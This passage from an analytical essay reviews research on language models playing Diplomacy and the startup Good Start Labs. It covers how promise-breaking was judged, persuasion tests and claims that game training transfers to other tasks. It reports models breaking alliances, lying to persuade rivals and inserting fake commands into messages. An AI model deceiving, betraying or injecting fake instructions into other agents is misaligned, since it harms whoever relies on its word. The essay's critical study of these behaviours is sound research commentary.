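The judge's instructions probably add more false betrayals, because they count phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements. If France suggests a joint attack on Germany and calls it off after Italy refuses, the judge may record a broken promise, since the second-stage prompt includes the promise and the actions that followed but not Italy's reply. The same can happen with a conditional offer when the other player doesn't meet the condition.

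The method can also miss real betrayals, including the paper's own best example. In autumn 1906 Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy pull back two armies and offered to discuss a demilitarised zone in return. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied fully. In spring 1908 Kimi-K2 invaded anyway, after noting in its diary that its army in Tuscany was well placed to take Rome. The judge checks only the next set of orders, so it would not connect this invasion with the 1906 agreement.

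To test the judging, the team had three copies of GPT-4o assess the same 50 messages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They agreed 84 percent of the time. Much of that would happen by chance, since judges who usually give the same answer will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.5 implies that chance alone would produce 68 percent agreement, and that the judges achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. This is moderate agreement, but the judges are copies of one model and are likely to share the same misunderstandings. A better test would be to compare them with human readers, as in the comparison that exposed many false alarms in the program Wongkamjan and colleagues used.

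For these reasons, 51.2 percent should not be read as the share of promises that Kimi-K2 made in bad faith. It also can't be compared with the rate reported for CICERO, because that rate is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

The differences between the models are more informative, because every model faced the same judge and the same awkward rules for support. Part of the gap between Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from what they promised. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises and a quarter of Gemini's were offers of joint attack, which every model broke often. If Gemini had made Kimi-K2's mix of promises but still broken each type as often as it did, its overall rate would have been about 40 percent. The remaining 11-point gap comes mostly from promises of defence and neutrality. Kimi-K2 broke 49.3 percent of its defensive promises and Gemini 18.9 percent. Breaking a non-aggression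 pact normally takes a deliberate order to attack, so clumsiness is a poor explanation. With eight games each, this is reasonable evidence that Kimi-K2 was the less trustworthy ally.

It gained little from this. Kimi-K2 scored 40.6 on the benchmark and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Four models are too few to settle whether betrayal improves a model's score, but these results don't support the idea that the best players lie most.

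The published rates don't separate planned lies from mistakes and changes of mind. The team could have got closer to intent by using each model's summary, which should record which agreements it means to keep. In the preprint, Duffy and colleagues said the promise tracker could be adapted to other fields where AI truthfulness is crucial, but they dropped that claim from the conference version.

### What the paper adds on o3 and Claude

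The paper gives no betrayal rates for o3, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek's R1. Every's launch essay portrayed o3 as a schemer and Claude as a peacemaker, but readers can't use the paper's numbers to check these most famous claims about the June games.

One figure plots models' ratings of their rivals against the number of supply centres the models own. Most models came to see the others as enemies as they gained centres, even though the others' opinion of them stayed closer to neutral. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, and Duffy wrote in Every that Claude "actually softened with strength".

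This is consistent with Claude being peaceful, but the ratings are private opinions, not actions, and a model can evidently rate other players warmly and still plot against them. Llama 4 Maverick, which Duffy named as one of the biggest schemers, rated other players more warmly than they rated it about 40 percent of the time.

The paper describes Kimi-K2's play in the most detail. The model bullied Italy in one game and gave in to o3 in another. Playing Turkey, it gave Constantinople to o3's Russia in exchange for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia then attacked Ankara, and by autumn 1905 Turkey had lost its last centre. Kimi-K2 agreed to disband its remaining fleet and passed on intelligence about Italy. The preprint describes the contrast between the two games as a sign of "sophisticated opponent modeling", meaning that Kimi-K2 had judged how strong each opponent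 was. The conference version drops the word "sophisticated". This is better wording because the countries and positions differed between the games, and Kimi-K2 may have been responding to the armies on its border rather than to the skill of the model behind them.

### Persuading a hostile table

The last experiment tested which kinds of persuasion work on another model. The team set up a position in spring 1920 in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told Turkey to improve those relationships in a single phase of negotiation, using one assigned method, such as reason, a sincere apology, a lie, or an appeal to empathy or fairness. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials for each method, and Mistral-Small played the other six powers. An attempt counted as a success if the other player's rating of Turkey rose at all from "enemy".

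Lies succeeded 11 percent of the time. Apologies also worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy and fairness, whose effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In another condition, Turkey could insert a fake command into its messages, and 31 percent of these attempts succeeded. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success with ordinary argument.

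Duffy and colleagues call the success of deception perhaps their most concerning result. But nearly nine in ten lies failed, and the success of apologies suggests that Mistral-Small responds to more than lies. They describe "authentic displays of regret", though the models apologised because their instructions told them to. The measure of success is also weak. Turkey could succeed by moving from "enemy" to "unfriendly", and the experiment stopped before anyone gave orders, so it doesn't show whether any army would have moved differently.

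All the targets were copies of one small model, so the experiment could not support a firm conclusion about models in general. The preprint nevertheless concluded that the results showed how vulnerable models are to manipulation by other AI systems. In the conference version, Duffy and colleagues limit this claim to "Mistral-Small, and possibly other models".

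## Good Start Labs: from testing models with games to training them

The conference version of the Diplomacy paper lists Duffy and Marques under Good Start Labs, the company they had formed from the project. The company started in October 2025 with $3.6 million, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025). The venture capital firms General Catalyst and Inovia led the funding round. Every and several people from AI laboratories, including DeepMind, also invested. The company is based in Brooklyn and has an office in Toronto, according to Inovia's *About Good Start Labs*.

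Good Start Labs' first product is evaluation. Duffy told Every that the team had tested models for OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and that each lab has its own priorities, such as trustworthiness, long-term strategy or vision. A lab can then use the same games and the data they produce to train its model.

General Intuition, which also trains models with game data, raised $220 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion, as Takahashi (2026) reported in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*. That round alone was about 60 times Good Start Labs' initial funding.

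Duffy has a financial interest in the claim that games make models better, as does Every, which owns shares in the company and publishes his essays about it. He also helped OpenAI evaluate GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, the same month his team posted a paper ranking OpenAI's o3 first. There is no sign that this work affected the results. Duffy reported that GPT-5 did poorly with the plain prompts, and anyone can rerun the benchmark because its code is public. The company's statements about training are much harder for outsiders to check.

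### How one game can both test and train

A game engine describes the position, enforces the rules and keeps score. To test a model, a lab records the score and leaves the model unchanged. To train it by reinforcement learning, the lab has the model play many games, then adjusts its parameters to make the choices from higher-scoring games more likely. Researchers call a task set up for this purpose a reinforcement learning environment.

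Somebody still has to decide what earns a reward. If only a win counts, a Diplomacy model has very little to learn from, because it gets just one result for hundreds of messages and orders. Rewarding each legal order or captured supply centre gives quicker feedback, but it may teach a narrower skill.

Duffy's larger claim is that training a model on a game also improves it at other tasks, an effect known as transfer. He made the case in the column Playtesting, which began in November 2025 with his *AI Ran Out of Internet. Now It's Learning by Playing Games Again*. Older programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue could do nothing outside their own game. Language models start with broad knowledge, so practice at one task might strengthen a skill they use in many. His best precedent is DeepSeek's R1, which learned from maths and programming problems with checkable answers and became good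 at reasoning more generally.

He also argues from human experience, citing a study in which surgeons who had played video games made 37 percent fewer errors than colleagues who hadn't. But people with quick, steady hands may be more likely to enjoy video games, so the games may not have taught the surgeons anything.

### The Diplomacy training experiment

The company's main evidence for transfer is Duffy's *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (2026). His team trained Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. He reports that the model then did over 10 percent better on other games, such as Wordle and the cooperative card game Hanabi. It also improved on Tau2, which tests how AI agents handle customer support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial work such as monitoring and maintaining equipment.

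Duffy's explanation is that Diplomacy rewards players for keeping track of context, adjusting to shifting priorities and communicating strategically. Customer support needs the same abilities, because customers leave things out and change their requests.

That could be right, but the essay gives readers very little to judge it by. It includes a graph, but the text gives no scores for Tau2 or AssetOpsBench, before or after training. It also leaves unclear whether "over 10 percent" is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. A model that started at 40 percent would reach 44 in the first case and 50 in the second. Duffy doesn't say how many times the team repeated the training or how much the scores varied. The graph's caption refers to improvement on "certain benchmarks", so the model may have stayed the same or got worse on others.

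The most important omission is a control. The training may have mainly taught Qwen to write its answers in the required format. A badly formatted order fails in Diplomacy, and a badly formatted command usually fails in a test of AI agents, so the model could improve at both without getting better at strategy. The team could check this by training a second copy for just as long on a task with equally strict formatting but no strategy, or by training a copy on Diplomacy with random rewards. Duffy mentions neither check, and he doesn't say what the actual training rewarded.

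The company's public code doesn't fill these gaps. Good Start Labs' GitHub page, *AI Research Through Gaming*, lists the Diplomacy harness and a copy of a general reinforcement learning tool, but no technical report on the experiment.

Duffy says Arcee, an American developer of open models, is using the Diplomacy environment to train its Trinity models, including a flagship with 400 billion parameters. He gives no results from this training.

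There is even less evidence for 1830, a board game in which players trade shares in American railway companies and run the ones they control. An AI Engineer profile credits Duffy with research on the game that found "apparent improvements" in work with corporate filings, the documents in which companies disclose their finances. A connection is plausible, since both tasks involve working out what a company is worth. But the profile describes the work as an early investigation and doesn't name a model or test or give any scores.

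### Snake and mathematics

The best evidence that training on games improves other skills comes from a study that predates the company. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on simple games and found that it improved at mathematics. Duffy often cites the study, and he told Every that he was working with one of its researchers, at Rice University.

The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and can read images as well as text. In the first game, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten grid, and a snake dies if it hits the edge, itself or its rival. Given a position, the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In the second game, Rotation, the model had to identify whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees between two views. The researchers generated 36,000 examples for each game.

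An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 0.1 for being in the right format. The training method compares several answers to the same question. If the model gives k answers, and answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (the average reward of the other k − 1 answers)

Suppose the model gives four properly formatted answers and only one is correct. The correct answer gets a reward of 1.1 and the others get 0.1 each. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three, so the correct answer's advantage is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1, and each wrong answer's is 0.1 − 0.43 = −0.33. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

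Xie and colleagues then gave the model tests that had nothing to do with either game. They compared it with MM-Eureka, a version of the same Qwen model that other researchers had trained on maths problems. The scores below are average percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Maths with images | Geometry | Arithmetic about pictured blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
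| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Rotation | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 |
| Both games | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 |
| Maths problems (MM-Eureka) | 50.1 | 28.4 | 79.3 |
| Snake with random answers marked correct | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |

The last row is a kind of control that Duffy's essay lacks. Earlier studies found that some models improve at maths even when the training rewards random answers. Here, random rewards produced almost no gain, so the model must have learned something from the correct moves.

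In his interview with Every, Duffy said that playing games had improved vision models' maths more than practising maths had. This is only narrowly true of the averages. The model trained on both games beat MM-Eureka by half a point, which could easily be chance, and the model trained on Snake alone scored lower than MM-Eureka. The large lead in geometry isn't informative either, because MM-Eureka scored 3.8 percent on one of the two geometry tests, where the original model had scored 45.6. A drop that large looks more like trouble with the answer format than ignorance of geometry.

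The gain in maths also depended on hints about how to reason, which the researchers included in their description of the game. One hint was to find the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Without the hints, training on Snake raised the maths score by 0.3 points instead of 1.7. So most of this gain came from a version of Snake in which the model was already practising a little maths, as Duffy acknowledged in the interview. The improvement on pictured blocks is more impressive, because the model still reached 80.4 percent without the hints.

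Even transfer between games was inconsistent. On seven Atari games the model hadn't trained on, its combined score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. But Ms. Pac-Man alone accounted for 700 points of the increase, and the model's score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

The study makes Duffy's general idea more credible, but it can't replace the details missing from his own experiment. Each Snake example was a separate puzzle with a known answer, and the model got its reward immediately. In Diplomacy, nobody can say for certain which message was right to send, and a message's effects may not appear for several turns. The skills that transferred from Snake and Rotation were also fairly close to the games. Snake helped most with coordinates and algebraic expressions, and Rotation with angles and lengths. Customer support is very different from Diplomacy, though the two may share the skill of tracking a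 conversation.

### Bad Cards and the Battle of the Bots

Unlike AI Diplomacy, the company's second game, Bad Cards, includes human players. It is an online party game in the style of Cards Against Humanity, in which players compete to give the funniest answer to a silly prompt. Duffy gives the example "What's the secret ingredient in Grandma's cookies?" By February 2026, the company's AI agents had played hundreds of thousands of rounds alongside two million people. The company planned to use the results for LOL Arena, a leaderboard of the funniest models, and to sell the data for training.

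In November 2025 the best model, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, picked the card that people found funniest 47 percent of the time. Duffy took this to mean that models had plenty of room to improve, but he doesn't say how many cards the model chose from. With two cards, it could do better by guessing, while with ten, 47 percent would be impressive. It would also help to know how often one person's choice matches the group's. People disagree about jokes, so even an excellent judge of humour might not score much higher.

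Training on these votes carries the same risk as training on the thumbs-up ratings that Duffy blames for ChatGPT's flattery, since a model could learn to win votes with shock value. That may be fine in Bad Cards, but a company that wants a generally funnier assistant would have to check what else the model had learned.

People would also have taken part in the Battle of the Bots, a contest in which each entrant writes instructions for an AI agent that plays Diplomacy. Duffy wanted to know whether a Diplomacy champion would beat a skilled prompt writer, or whether both would lose to someone whose agent sent its rivals fake administrator commands. The experiment would have been useful because it could have separated knowledge of the game from skill at instructing a model.

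It's unclear whether the contest took place. In August 2025, Every announced it for September, with $1,000 in prize money. In November, Duffy said it would happen in January 2026, but his essay of 3 February doesn't mention it. The company's GitHub page says the company hosts tournaments, but gives no winner or results.

### Whether honesty would carry over

Transfer matters for honesty as well as skill. Duffy's intuition was that honesty learned in Diplomacy would carry over to other settings, by analogy with language. As models grew, he told Dan Shipper, they stopped keeping a separate version of "large" for each language and developed one shared meaning. A model might likewise have a single concept of honesty, and honesty training in Diplomacy would then affect its behaviour everywhere. He also imagined Diplomacy players pretending to be customer service agents, which would make the training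 more like the work a company needs a model to do honestly.

But a model can have a single concept of lying and still lie only in some settings. A model that learns "never lie" and one that learns "never lie in Diplomacy" would earn exactly the same rewards during training, so only a test outside the game could distinguish them.

Duffy has published no such test. His two Playtesting essays report no measure of honesty before or after training. Tau2 and AssetOpsBench measure competence, so the improvements on them, whatever their size, don't show whether training changed the models' honesty.

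If skills transfer as readily as Duffy believes, deceit might transfer too. In its announcement of the company, Every says that AI Diplomacy calls for models to "lie, cheat, and betray each other to win the game". In his February essay, Duffy approvingly quotes a colleague who says, "You become good at whatever the system rewards." A model that learns to win under the ordinary rules could therefore learn to mislead people as well as to plan, and do both in customer support. Duffy doesn't say whether Qwen's training penalised broken promises. A better Tau2 score wouldn't rule the problem out, because an agent can mislead a customer while resolving their request.

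Good Start Labs could investigate this with its existing tools. It could train one copy of a model to win under the ordinary rules and another with a penalty for breaking promises, then compare both with the original model on tasks that don't resemble a game. It would need a more reliable judge than the one in the research paper, which could mistake a bungled order for a betrayal. Even with a good judge, the penalised model might learn to mislead its allies with hints instead of explicit promises, which would lower its betrayal rate without making it more honest.
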